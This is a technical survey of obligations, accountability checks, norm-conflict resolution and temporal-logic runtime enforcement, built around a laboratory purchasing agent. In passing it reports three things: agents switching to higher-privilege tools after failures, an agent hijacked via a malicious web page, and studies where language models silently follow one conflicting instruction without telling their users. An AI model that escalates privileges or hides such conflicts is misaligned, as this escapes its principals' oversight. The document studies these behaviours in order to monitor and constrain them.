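The system should not give someone a duty that they won't be allowed to perform. But rights can change before the deadline, so the monitor has to make an assumption about how they will change. If it refused every duty that might become impossible, a chief executive could not edit a file when doing so created an obligation, because the board might dismiss her within five minutes. If it instead accepted any duty that might become possible, a mailroom employee could take on one that only the chief executive can perform, because the board might promote him in time.

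Irwin and colleagues assume that all subjects fulfil their obligations and do nothing else. A state is accountable if, under this assumption, every subject will be allowed to do what they have to do. In an accountable state, every obligation will be met if all subjects are diligent. If an obligation is not met, the first subject to miss a deadline is responsible.

The definition comes in two strengths. A state is strongly accountable if no sequence of steps in which subjects only fulfil obligations, and violate none, leads to a time t at which

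- some pending obligation has t_s ≤ t ≤ t_e, and
- no rule permits its subject to perform the action.

For weak accountability, the first condition becomes t = t_e, so permission is guaranteed only at the end of the window, whereas strong accountability guarantees it throughout. When someone requests an action that no obligation requires, the monitor checks the state that would result. It can refuse the action, or allow it and change the obligations so that the state stays accountable.

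Suppose an administrator tidying up old permissions tries to remove the agent's record keeper role at 15:00 on Monday, while both records are pending. Under ordinary role-based access control, the removal succeeds. The problem first appears at 08:00 on Tuesday, when the system refuses the agent's first record, and by midday the agent has missed two deadlines through no fault of its own. A monitor that maintains accountability refuses the removal on Monday, because it would leave the agent with duties that no rule lets it perform. Once the agent has filed both records, the administrator can remove the role.

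Now suppose the administrator wants to suspend the role only overnight, and accepts a duty to restore it between 06:00 and 07:00 on Tuesday. The resulting state is weakly accountable, because the agent can still meet both deadlines. It is not strongly accountable, because the system would refuse a record at 20:00 on Monday. Irwin and colleagues recommend the strong version when the system doesn't know when people are available, as in a company with flexible hours. For automated agents that can keep trying, they suggest a third version, which guarantees only that a suitable moment exists in the window. That would suit the purchasing agent only if its developer has made it retry. Caution is needed here, because temporary failures in Yang and colleagues' experiments made agents more likely to switch to higher-privilege tools.

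### The cost of checking

In the fully general model, no program can always decide whether a state is accountable. Irwin and colleagues prove this with an action that performs one step of an arbitrary computation and creates a duty to perform the next step. The action becomes impossible once the computation halts, so deciding accountability would mean deciding whether any given program halts.

They then identify three conditions that together make the check easy:

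- **No cascades.** Fulfilling an obligation never creates another.
- **Monotonicity.** Once a subject may perform an action, they always may.
- **Commutativity.** The order of two permitted actions doesn't affect the result.

For n pending obligations and m policy rules, checking weak accountability then takes time proportional to nm. The program tests whether each action would be permitted at its deadline if everyone acted at the last possible moment. Checking strong accountability takes time proportional to n²m, because the program has to work out, for each obligation, which others are certain to be finished before its window opens. If any one of the three conditions fails, the general problem becomes co-NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

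These conditions exclude the conference example, which has cascades because submitting a required review creates duties to discuss and vote. They also exclude any system in which an administrator can revoke a role, since that violates monotonicity. The easy case therefore doesn't cover the dispute over the record keeper role.

Irwin and colleagues therefore also study a concrete system, in which the state is a table of who has which right over which object, and actions add or remove entries. Obligatory actions still create no further obligations. Strong accountability can then be checked in time proportional to n⁴m², where m is now the size of the policy. Weak accountability guarantees less, but checking it remains co-NP-hard. It allows the time windows of two obligations to overlap when one depends on the other, which strong accountability forbids, so the program must work out which orders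 of events are possible.

Winsborough, Irwin and Yu, in *Obligations that Require and Affect Authorizations*, report that the algorithm in the published conference paper rejected some strongly accountable states. The technical report gives an example of why the check is difficult. One duty grants right r₁ and revokes r₂, another does the reverse, and their time windows overlap. Neither right is guaranteed afterwards, but "r₁ or r₂" is, because whichever duty comes last leaves one of them in place.

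Pontual (2011), in *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations*, applied the model to a simplified form of role-based access control. Checking strong accountability in this system takes time proportional to n² log n times the size of the policy. Adding one obligation to an accountable set took under 8 milliseconds with very large policies and sets of obligations, which is fast enough to check before each tool call. Pontual wrote the test policies by hand for lack of real ones, so the timings show that the method scales but don't measure how often it would refuse legitimate requests. Checking weak accountability is co-NP-complete in this system too, although a special-purpose algorithm and a model checker (a program that explores the possible sequences of events) both handled many sets of moderate size.

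Neither concrete system can keep a running total. If rule E obliged the agent to buy a reagent, whether the agent could do so would depend on how much of rule A's daily budget was left, and these efficient checks do not cover that.

### Cascades, blame and repair

Fulfilling one obligation often creates another. In Pontual's example, when a sales assistant submits a purchase order, a clerk must issue a cheque, which a manager must then verify and approve. The clerk may act at any time within a window, so nobody knows in advance exactly when the manager's window will begin, and the uncertainty grows with each further obligation. Different rules may also permit the same action but create different obligations, and a policy with a loop can create obligations forever.

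Pontual proves that checking strong accountability is NP-hard if chains are unrestricted. The check becomes manageable if only one rule permits each action in a chain, the policy has no loops, and each new window depends on when the previous one ends, not on when someone acts. In one test where a single obligation led to 1,000 others, the check took at most 110 milliseconds. Obligations that repeat forever at fixed intervals are also manageable, because their combined schedule eventually repeats and the program needs to check only a limited stretch.

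Accountability makes it easy to assign blame for a single failure. If the system was in an accountable state and the reagent record is missing, the agent could have filed it and didn't. Blame is harder to assign when several obligations fail together. In an example from Winsborough and colleagues, Carol has to send her boss a report that Alice and Bob each had a duty to prepare, and neither did. Alice and Bob may not be equally at fault, since the report could have been Alice's job and only a training exercise for Bob. Analysing which duties depended on which can't reveal this difference. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2008), in *Assigning responsibility for failed obligations*, therefore track responsibility while the system runs. Under one possible policy, if several obligations could each secure the right that a later one needs, the earliest of them is responsible for it. A related question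 is who is responsible when a purchasing agent passes its filing duty to a helper. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues, in *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility*, formally define several aspects of responsibility, including causal responsibility.

Sometimes the administrator has to break accountability on purpose. If someone has hijacked the purchasing agent through a malicious web page, the administrator should revoke its roles immediately, even if records are pending. Pontual accepts that administrators must be able to force a revocation, and describes how they can repair the set of obligations afterwards. They can remove an obligation, reschedule it, assign it to someone else or add a new one that restores a missing right. The laboratory could assign the two records to a member of staff. To show what else such a change would affect, Pontual, Chowdhury and colleagues (2011),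 in *On the management of user obligations*, compute a "slice" of the obligations that the administrator may need to consider.

### Duties before, during and after access

The usage control model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004 attaches duties to the period of use as well as the initial request. According to Dougherty and colleagues, its obligations are conditions on the present or past that limit access, and its only constraint on the future is a condition that must hold while access lasts. For example, the purchasing agent might have to accept a supplier's terms before ordering, or keep a logging service running while it uses the supplier's website. A monitor can enforce both duties by refusing or ending access. Rule C falls outside this model because the record is due after the agent has finished using its right to order.

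The laboratory could make rule C enforceable by requiring the agent to file the record before placing the order. The monitor could then refuse the order until the record was filed. But the record could not include anything that the agent learns only from the supplier's confirmation, and a fault in the filing system would delay an urgent reagent. *An obligation model bridging access control policies and privacy policies* (2008) describes a version of role-based access control, designed for privacy, that supports duties before and after access, including conditional and repeating ones.

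More widely used policy languages were slow to adopt such detail. XACML lets a policy attach obligations to a decision, but *On practical specification and enforcement of obligations* (2012) criticises it for largely leaving unspecified what those obligations contain and how to handle them. The paper's design represents each obligation as a state machine that exchanges events with the access control system, and its prototype, ExtXACML, accepts new types of obligation as modules.

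### Duties without a deontic operator

An obligation in Irwin and colleagues' model is a record of who must do what and when. It doesn't logically imply any further duties, so Ross's paradox cannot arise. For rule C, the laboratory loses nothing by doing without deontic logic, and even gains something. Standard deontic logic only lets one infer that an obligatory action is permitted, while the accountability check prevents administrators from leaving someone obliged to do something they aren't permitted to do.

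Rule D is harder, because only permitted actions create duties. The laboratory could add a second rule for orders that permits an unapproved supplier during a shortage and requires the agent to send an alert within an hour, but the order would then no longer breach rule B. This suits managers who regard emergency purchases as lawful, but not those who want to record them as violations. A missed deadline also cannot trigger a remedy by itself, because the system marks the obligation as violated but creates new duties only when someone acts.

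A shortage on the shelf triggers rule E, but Irwin and colleagues leave duties triggered by events to future work. As in an electronic institution, a storekeeper's report of the shortage could create the agent's duty to order. But if the system knows that only an unapproved supplier has the reagent, and rule B forbids the order, the agent cannot fulfil the duty. A monitor that protects accountability by refusing requests would then refuse the storekeeper's report, and the shortage would remain. The check finds the conflict between B and E before anyone misses a deadline, but the model has no priorities for resolving it.

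Dougherty and colleagues remove some of these limits, still without a deontic operator. Their policies can attach duties to refusals as well as permissions, so the laboratory could block an unapproved order and still require an alert about the attempt. Their obligations also have an internal state, such as the amount a buyer still owes on a debt paid in instalments. They grouped the types of obligation in *Black's Law Dictionary* into 21 classes relevant to computing and found that their model supports all but two. One supported class contains secondary obligations, including those that compensate for the breach of another obligation. The rule that creates a compensating obligation checks the status of the original one, which is all that a contrary-to-duty obligation requires at runtime.

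So a program can monitor duties, even those that follow a violation, without a separate deontic language, provided that its rules can refer to the status of other obligations. But Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that compensating actions have no special status in their model, so an analyst can't reason about them directly when analysing a policy in advance. If the laboratory's managers want to know whether a prompt alert makes up for an unapproved order, they need a language that marks the alert as a remedy, as the reparation chains of defeasible logic do.

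## Detecting and resolving conflicts between norms

An accountability check can show that the purchasing agent will be unable to perform a duty, but it doesn't propose a change to the rules. *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes a method that finds the exact actions on which two norms conflict and rewrites one of the norms to exclude those actions.

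### The test for a conflict

A norm in their notation is a tuple

⟨X_{a:r} φ ∧ γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ, t_d, t_a, t_e⟩.

X is O for an obligation, P for a permission or F for a prohibition. The bearer is a, the role is r, and φ is an action with arguments, such as order(item, supplier, price). Each constraint γ compares two terms using =, ≠, >, ≥, < or ≤. The three times are when someone declared the norm, when it becomes active and when it expires. Capital letters stand for variables, so a norm whose bearer is a variable applies to every agent.

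A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if three conditions hold:

1. Their terms unify, which means that some choice of values for the variables makes the bearers, roles and actions identical.
2. The constraints of both norms can hold together under that choice.
3. Their active periods overlap.

The paper's example, without the times, is

P_{A:R} p(c, X) ∧ X > 50

F_{a:b} p(Y, Z) ∧ Z < 100.

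The permission lets any agent A in any role R perform p(c, X) when X is above 50. The prohibition bars agent a in role b from performing p(Y, Z) for any Y when Z is below 100. Setting A = a, R = b, Y = c and X = Z makes the terms identical, so the norms conflict for numbers between 50 and 100 if the periods in which they apply overlap. At 40 only the prohibition applies, and at 120 only the permission applies.

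Some researchers call a clash between a permission and a prohibition an "inconsistency" and reserve "conflict" for a clash between an obligation and a prohibition. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues explain in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments* that an agent can always avoid a violation by leaving the permission unused. A policy engine doesn't have this option because it has to answer yes or no when the agent asks to act.

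### Rule B against rule E

Suppose the laboratory has approved two suppliers, Alfa and Beta, and on Monday only Gamma has the reagent. The two rules become

B: F_{A:buyer} order(I, S, P) ∧ S ≠ alfa ∧ S ≠ beta

E: O_{agent:buyer} order(I, S, P) ∧ I = reagent ∧ S = gamma.

The method doesn't cover conditional norms, and *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2009) only sketches how to add them. A separate program therefore has to create E when the reagent runs out at 10:00 and set it to expire at 14:00. The terms unify with A = agent, and Gamma is neither Alfa nor Beta. Rule B is active all year, so the two periods overlap for four hours. The program can report the conflict at 10:00, an hour and a half before the agent places its order.

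To test rule A against rule E, a program again has to convert the day's remaining budget into a ban on orders above that amount. If 700 euros remain after the glassware order, the program finds a conflict if the reagent costs 800 euros but not if it costs 600.

The encoding of E above names Gamma, whereas the laboratory's rule is to order from "any supplier that has it". Leaving S open in E would not capture this rule, because the method reads every variable as "for all". That reading is right for a prohibition, but it would oblige the agent to order from every supplier. Suppose Alfa also has the reagent. With S open, E still unifies with B at S = gamma, so the program reports a conflict, although the agent could order from Alfa. Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally require an agent to act once, with one of the possible values, and they leave this case to later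 work.

An obligation of that kind conflicts with a prohibition only if the prohibition rules out every way of fulfilling it. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, describes how obligations are classified in NoA, an earlier agent architecture that Kollingbaum developed with Timothy Norman. An obligation is strongly consistent if every plan for fulfilling it is free of conflict, weakly consistent if at least one plan is, and strongly inconsistent if none is. Rule E is weakly consistent while Alfa has stock and strongly inconsistent on Monday.

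### Curtailment

To remove a conflict, the program curtails one norm by adding the negated constraints of the other, which can split the curtailed norm into several. For example, one norm might oblige an agent to place a sensor on a grid with x between 10 and 50 and y between 5 and 45, while another forbids placing it with x between 5 and 60 and y between 15 and 40. Curtailing the prohibition leaves two separate strips of its rectangle, one with x from 5 to just below 10 and one with x from just above 50 to 60, and each strip needs its own prohibition.

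In general, negating a conjunction gives a disjunction:

¬(γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₘ) ≡ ¬γ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬γₘ.

A single norm can hold only a conjunction of constraints, so the program creates one candidate for each negated constraint and discards any candidate whose constraints can't all be true. Curtailing rule B to make room for E leaves three:

- Buyers other than the agent must not order from unapproved suppliers.
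- Buyers must not order anything except the reagent from unapproved suppliers.
- Buyers must not order from any unapproved supplier except Gamma.

Any one of these would resolve the conflict, but Kollingbaum and colleagues recommend keeping all three, to preserve as much of the original ban as possible. An order is then forbidden if any of the three forbids it, and the ban is lifted only for ordering the reagent from Gamma. With the third candidate alone, the agent could also buy its paper towels there.

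Curtailing E instead means adding S = alfa or S = beta to an obligation that already contains the constraint S = gamma. Both additions contradict that constraint, so no candidate remains and the duty to buy the reagent disappears.

Keeping all the candidates causes a problem if E doesn't specify the supplier. Curtailment then produces one obligation to order from Alfa and another to order from Beta, and an agent that obeys both buys the reagent twice. Kollingbaum and colleagues recognise that such obligations would need an "or", which their notation doesn't have.

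A curtailed norm also keeps its original active period, so the exception for Gamma would last all year instead of just the four hours of the shortage. *Managing Conflict Resolution* addresses this by keeping a history of the norms. When someone removes a norm, the program returns to the set that existed before that norm was added, then adds the later norms again one by one. The laboratory therefore has to delete E as soon as the agent has ordered the reagent or the deadline has passed. Anyone who later reviews the 11:30 order must judge it by the norms in force at 11:30, because by the afternoon rule B no longer contains the exception.

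Repeatedly curtailing a prohibition can produce exponentially many norms. If each of k conflicts splits every remaining piece into three, the program ends up with 3ᵏ norms. Santos and colleagues report that adding or removing a norm has exponential complexity in the worst case.

### Choosing the norm that gives way

The method does not determine whether to choose B or E. Kollingbaum and colleagues leave that choice to the designer, who settles it in advance through curtailment policies. Each policy specifies two patterns of norm and a condition under which a norm matching the first is curtailed if it conflicts with one matching the second. For example, a policy can curtail a prohibition if it was declared before the conflicting permission. The published algorithm has no branch for a conflict that no policy covers, or for a new norm that conflicts with nothing, so an implementer has to add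 both.

A designer could also give one type of norm precedence in every conflict. An earlier version of the method always curtailed the prohibition, to leave agents as many options as possible, while a related system called SCIFF always favours the prohibition. Many policy engines likewise let denials override permissions.

The legal principles are more discriminating, but they can disagree. Suppose the university's procurement office issued rule B in January, and the head of the laboratory, who has less authority, issued rule E in March:

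| Principle | Norm that gives way | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The higher authority prevails | E | Leaves the shelf empty |
| The more recent norm prevails | B | Orders from Gamma |
| The more specific norm prevails | Neither is more specific | No answer |
| An explicit priority for critical supplies | B | Orders from Gamma |

If the procurement office reissues its January text in May without changing a word, recency switches to rule B.

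Restricting when each principle applies removes some of the disagreement. OWL-POLAR, a policy framework that Santos and colleagues review, uses recency only to compare norms from the same authority, because dates from different authorities can mislead. It uses specificity only when the narrower norm can count as an exception and both norms come from the same organisation. Under these restrictions, authority alone decides the case in the table, and the shelf stays empty. This result is predictable, but the procurement office may never have considered reagents.

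Nir Oren and colleagues (2008) instead represent norms as nodes in a graph and conflicts as edges between them. One of their heuristics keeps the largest set of norms that don't conflict with each other. If Gamma charges 800 euros, E conflicts with both A and B, so this heuristic drops E and keeps A and B. It counts norms without weighing what each one protects. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) also uses a graph to select norms, but its method can narrow a norm instead of discarding it and lets the designer decide which norms matter most.

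Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, combine recency with specificity for an assistant whose user keeps adding instructions. In their examples, if a patient called Karli forbids sharing her medical records and later allows her husband to know her prescriptions, the permission becomes an exception. If she permits sharing her records in general but forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions, the ban holds regardless of which instruction came first. If she first says that her children must hear about her health conditions and later says "Do not share my medical records", the later ban cancels the duty. This reading is more cautious than the one many people would expect, in which the duty to her children survives as an exception. It does little harm when the subject is privacy but more when the duty protects someone.

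The system also treats an obligation as a mere permission, because its norms can block a plan but never start one. In the laboratory example, the result depends on how the duty is worded. "Order the reagent from any supplier that has it" only partly overlaps with rule B, and in a partial overlap the prohibition always takes precedence. But if a program restates the duty at 10:00 as "order the reagent from Gamma", the new norm falls entirely within the scope of B and is more recent, so it counts as an exception and the agent may order. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) traces the underlying classification, which separates norms that cover the same behaviour from norms that only partly overlap, to Alf Ross. Whoever translates the rules can unintentionally move a conflict from one class to another.

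### Conflicts through other actions

Two norms can conflict even if they never mention the same action. Kollingbaum and colleagues describe a research assistant's agent whose contract forbids claiming any expense except staff costs and travel. The agent needs an outside service to analyse data. A commercial service charges a fee, so choosing it creates an obligation to pay. No norm in the contract mentions paying. The conflict appears only when the program knows that paying for something eventually amounts to claiming it, which the designer states in a domain axiom:

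pay(X) → claim(X).

The program rewrites the duty to pay the fee as a duty to claim it, and the ordinary test then finds the conflict. The alternative is a free public service, but its requirement that users publish their data conflicts directly with another clause of the contract.

An axiom can also split a composite action into parts. If restocking a solvent consists of ordering and storing it, an obligation to restock 20 litres conflicts with a fire rule against storing more than 10 litres. The program follows such axioms recursively until it finds a direct conflict or runs out of axioms.

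The definition passes every kind of norm from a composite action to each of its parts. This is reasonable for obligations, since an agent that must restock must both order and store, but prohibiting a combination of actions does not prohibit each action in it. If a rule forbids the agent to approve a supplier and then order from it, the definition would also forbid the agent to place the order, even without the approval, and would produce false conflicts with every duty to buy something.

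Similar trouble arises when a rule forbids a state, such as having more than 10 litres of solvent in the building, without mentioning any action that might lead to it. Santos and colleagues describe a program called Conflict Checker. A later version records the state that each action requires and the state it produces, so it can compare the stock that would result from an order for 20 litres with the 10-litre limit.

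Delegation can create a conflict by moving a norm from one agent to another. Suppose the purchasing agent has a duty to order the reagent and passes the order to a helper whose role forbids buying chemicals. A delegation axiom transfers the duty to the helper, who now has both the duty and the prohibition, a conflict neither agent had before. Kollingbaum and colleagues note that a program also has to detect loops, in which agents pass a task back to one another.

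All of this depends on someone writing the axioms. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that relationships between actions can be hard to establish in practice, and Santos and colleagues found that every method in their survey required the designer to state them. When an agent discovers a new tool during a run, nobody will have stated how using it relates to other actions.

### Conflicts that depend on the state

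Some norms are compatible until circumstances change. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' rescue scenario, the commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers, team A must not share intelligence from its drones, and helicopters must not fly in bad weather. In good weather, the commander can send the team's own helicopters. In bad weather, the alternative is to ask team B, which is on land nearby, but team B needs the intelligence that team A must not share.

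The example also involves three norms, any two of which are compatible. The laboratory could face the same situation if 700 euros remained in Monday's budget and the reagent cost 800 euros from Alfa and 600 from Gamma. The agent could satisfy rules A and E by buying from Gamma, B and E by buying from Alfa, and A and B by buying nothing, but no action would satisfy all three. Santos and colleagues report that every detection method they reviewed compares norms two at a time, so none is designed to find such a conflict. A constraint solver could find it if someone supplied all three rules and the current prices and had it search for an order that satisfies them.

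Other methods look for conflicts by exploring possible sequences of events. Fenech and colleagues translate contracts into an automaton that accepts only compliant traces. A conflict is a reachable state from which every continuation violates some clause. For rules B and E, that state is a shortage in which only unapproved suppliers have stock. Tingting Li's method for systems governed by several institutions also generates possible traces and searches for facts that are true under one institution's rules and false under another's. It then computes the smallest revision of the lower-ranking institution's rules that removes the conflict.

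Santos and colleagues cite a proof that guaranteeing freedom from conflict at design time is computationally intractable for one model in which norms spread between activities. In *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) therefore detect and resolve conflicts as they arise in an electronic market, where a contract signed in one activity may create a duty to deliver goods in another. An agent that chooses its own steps needs such checks at run time even if its rules have passed an earlier review, because it may reach states that the review didn't cover.

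Most of the surveyed methods for indirect conflicts worked only within one agent architecture, and several publications provided no algorithm that others could analyse or reuse. Santos and colleagues concluded that no method was best in general. They also found almost no work on the ethics of resolving conflicts, though they considered it urgent for technologies such as driverless cars. The laboratory's choice also raises ethical questions if patients or a long-running experiment depend on the reagent.

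### Conflict detection since 2025

Solvers can now search precise rules for conflicts fairly routinely. In *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the problem solved when every condition is strictly true or false. It reappears when a condition is the output of a machine-learning classifier. Suppose a laboratory has one rule for critical reagents and another for office supplies, and a separate classifier recognises each category. Whoever wrote the rules assumed that no item is both, but an ambiguous product description can score above both classifiers' thresholds, and then both rules apply. Liu and colleagues built checks for such overlaps into a language for routing requests between AI models.

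A solver can also compare two versions of the same rules. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building compliance tests for AI agents, translates a set of compliance checks and a model of the agent's environment into logical formulas. The solver Z3 then searches for a trace, up to a fixed length, on which the two disagree. The laboratory could use this technique to look for a sequence of events that one translation of rule E accepts and another rejects.

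Language models can look for conflicts in rules that nobody has formalised. Earlier tools used conventional text processing. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from written contracts and sorts potential conflicts by type. *Can You Check That?* (2026) tested language models on 500 cases of possible conflict between network policies. GPT-5.5 classified all of them correctly, and the best small model classified 84% correctly. A system that combined small models with a logic check, and sent 16% of cases to a large model, reached 98.6%. The logic check can prove that two policies conflict but not that they are consistent.

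A model that can recognise a conflict may still not mention it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions of equal authority. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied, but in only 22% when carrying out ordinary tasks. In another 36% of the task responses they mentioned some tension, and in 42% they answered as if nothing were wrong. *ConInstruct* (2025) found a similar gap in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet openly acknowledged conflicts in 32% of cases when an instruction contained one or two, and in 64% when it contained five or six. A purchasing agent with B and E in its prompt might therefore follow one without telling the managers that the two conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also less likely to report a conflict when, as here, there were few of them.

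*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about basic inferences, such as the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". It is therefore safer to use a language model to find candidate conflicts and have a solver or a person decide which ones are real.

Resolution has advanced less than detection. IBM's *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) flag cases in which one policy allows content in a reply that another forbids, which helps policy writers negotiate. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reviews how systems handle such conflicts when they remain at runtime. Some apply a fixed rule, some take a vote, and some let a language model decide. Others select the policy whose text is most similar to the request, which introduces chance into a decision that should be predictable. None of these methods gives formal guarantees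 when the policies are of different kinds, such as a content guideline and a strict access rule.

### Conflicts in role-based access control

Role-based access control avoids the clash between B and E only because its PA relation contains permissions and no prohibitions. The test above needs a prohibition on one side, so it would never find a conflict in PA.

Role-based access control can hide a conflict that a language with explicit prohibitions would reveal. In 1995, Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens developed a deontic logic in which norms belong to roles. As Santos and colleagues describe it, each role is free of conflict, but one person may hold two roles that clash. In their example, a Christian must not kill, a soldier must kill an enemy when ordered to, and someone who is both needs a ranking of the roles. Suppose the laboratory gives its agent a trainee role, which is meant to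 exclude chemicals, and a buyer role, which includes them. In Cholvy and Cuppens's logic, the exclusion is a prohibition that conflicts with the buyer's permission, so somebody has to rank the roles. In role-based access control, the exclusion is only a missing permission. If the agent activates both roles, it gets the permissions of both and may order chemicals, although nobody decided that the buyer's permission should override the intended ban.

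## Monitoring and enforcing norms written in temporal logic

Once the laboratory has decided which rule gives way in a conflict, a program still has to compare the agent's conduct with the rules. Temporal logic suits this job because its operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "since", describe traces directly. The laboratory writes each rule as a formula, and existing tools turn the formula into a monitor or an enforcer.

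### Safety and liveness

A property is a set of infinite traces, and each rule corresponds to the set of traces that comply with it. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that complies. Rule B is a safety property, because once the agent orders from an unapproved supplier, nothing it does later can make the trace comply. "File a record of every order eventually" is a liveness property.

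Rule C is a safety property because it has a 24-hour deadline, provided that every infinite trace eventually reaches that deadline. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires the timestamps of an infinite trace to grow without bound. Otherwise, a trace could contain infinitely many events before the deadline and never reach it.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The norm "Never order from unapproved suppliers, and eventually record every order" already states a safety property followed by a liveness property.

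### Halting, suppressing and inserting

In 2000 Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes just the events so far and can do nothing except halt the system. If a trace breaks a rule but each of its finite prefixes could still have led to a compliant run, the monitor cannot halt the system at any point without also cutting off a run that would have complied.

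Some safety properties can't be enforced either. Halting the purchasing agent at 11:29 on Tuesday doesn't file the reagent record, and the deadline still passes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the general point that safeguards for AI systems can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base decisions only on what they observe.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended Schneider's model in 2005 with monitors that can also suppress and insert events. Such a monitor can hold an action back until the rest of an acceptable sequence arrives. For example, it could withhold each order until the agent has filed the record, then release both. This enforces some properties that are not safety properties, since an unrecorded order never reaches the supplier, however long the agent delays. But *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* calls such buffering unrealistic, and later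 models omit it. The purchasing agent may need the supplier's confirmation before it can write the record, in which case withholding the order would block both.

Messages from outside are harder to control than the agent's own actions. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) studies a monitor that sits between a system and its environment. The monitor can disable an output by discarding it, but to disable an input it has to close the channel on which the input would arrive, and it may then have to insert a default value so that the system doesn't wait forever. Such a monitor could stop the purchasing agent from reading a supplier's second quote before answering the first, but it couldn't enforce a rule that quotes stay below 1,000 euros, because it cannot choose what the environment sends.

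### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor sees only a finite beginning of the trace, so it needs three verdicts:

- **Violated:** no continuation complies.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation complies.
- **Undecided:** some continuations comply and others don't.

A rule is monitorable if a monitor can detect all its violations, or all its satisfactions, without ever giving a wrong verdict. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of a rule that is not monitorable, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A monitor can never reach a verdict on this rule, because an outstanding request may still be granted and a future request may go unanswered. If the grant has to come within five time units, a monitor can detect every violation.

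Nobody had studied this question for logics with explicit time limits until 2025, when Amara and colleagues gave a test for MTL, a widely used logic, that needs only the text of the formula. MTL builds its temporal statements from "until", written U. "Eventually φ" is ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is always true, and "always φ" is ¬(⊤ U ¬φ). The test counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect every violation of the formula, and if every count is even, it can detect every satisfaction.

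For a single order, the version of rule C without a deadline is

¬(⊤ U (order ∧ ¬(⊤ U file))).

The outer "until" lies inside one negation and the inner one inside two, so the formula passes neither test. With the 24-hour limit added, the inner "until" no longer counts. That leaves only the outer one, so a monitor can detect every violation. Amara and colleagues provide a compiler that produces the monitor. Their logics work with a finite list of actions, so expressing order numbers and prices requires a richer language.

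An "undecided" verdict can also include what remains to be checked. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns a shorter policy containing the rest. For rule C at noon on Monday, the shorter policy would contain two duties to file, each with its own deadline.

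Their logs mark each basic fact as true, false or unknown. A fact can be unknown because it lies in the future or because only a person can judge it, such as whether a hospital could feasibly have answered a patient's request sooner. They applied the method to the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule, HIPAA, that govern the transmission of health information. By their estimate, a program can settle every basic fact in 17 clauses and at least 80% of them in another 24.

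### The operators of metric first-order temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extends ordinary temporal logic with time limits and with variables that range over data such as suppliers and prices. Its traces are sequences of time-points, each with a timestamp and a finite set of events. In the table below, I is an interval such as [0, 24h]. An operator written without an interval has no time limit.

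| Formula | True at the current time-point if |
|---|---|
| ○_I φ (next) | φ holds at the next time-point, and the time until then lies in I |
| ●_I φ (previous) | φ held at the previous time-point, and the time since then lies in I |
| φ U_I ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, at a distance in I, and φ holds at every time-point before that |
| φ S_I ψ (since) | ψ holds now or held earlier, at a distance in I, and φ has held at every time-point after that, including now |
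| ◇_I φ (eventually) | φ holds now or later, at a distance in I |
| ◆_I φ (once) | φ holds now or held earlier, at a distance in I |
| □_I φ (always) | φ holds at every time-point from now on whose distance lies in I |

The laboratory's ordering system could report order(x, s, p) when the agent places order number x with supplier s at price p, along with file(x), alert(x), approve(s) and revoke(s). A supplier counts as approved if someone has approved it and nobody has revoked the approval since:

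approved(s) := ¬revoke(s) S approve(s).

Rules B and C then become

B: □ ∀x, s, p. order(x, s, p) → approved(s)

C: □ ∀x, s, p. order(x, s, p) → ◇[0, 24h] file(x).

Rule D needs two formulas, one for the duty and one against false alarms:

D₁: □ ∀x, s, p. (order(x, s, p) ∧ ¬approved(s)) → ◇[0, 1h] alert(x)

D₂: □ ∀x. alert(x) → ◆ ∃s, p. (order(x, s, p) ∧ ¬approved(s)).

The contradiction that rules B and D caused in standard deontic logic doesn't arise here, because these formulas only sort traces into compliant and non-compliant ones. But writing them shows that the managers haven't decided whether the "once" in D₂ has a time limit. With a one-hour limit, an alert sent after 90 minutes would break both D₁ and D₂, while without a limit it would break only D₁.

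Rule A needs a sum, which basic MFOTL lacks and *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* adds. If each order also carries its date d, rule A becomes

□ ∀x, s, p, d, t. (order(x, s, p, d) ∧ t ← SUM(p′; d) ◆ order(x′, s′, p′, d)) → t ≤ 5,000.

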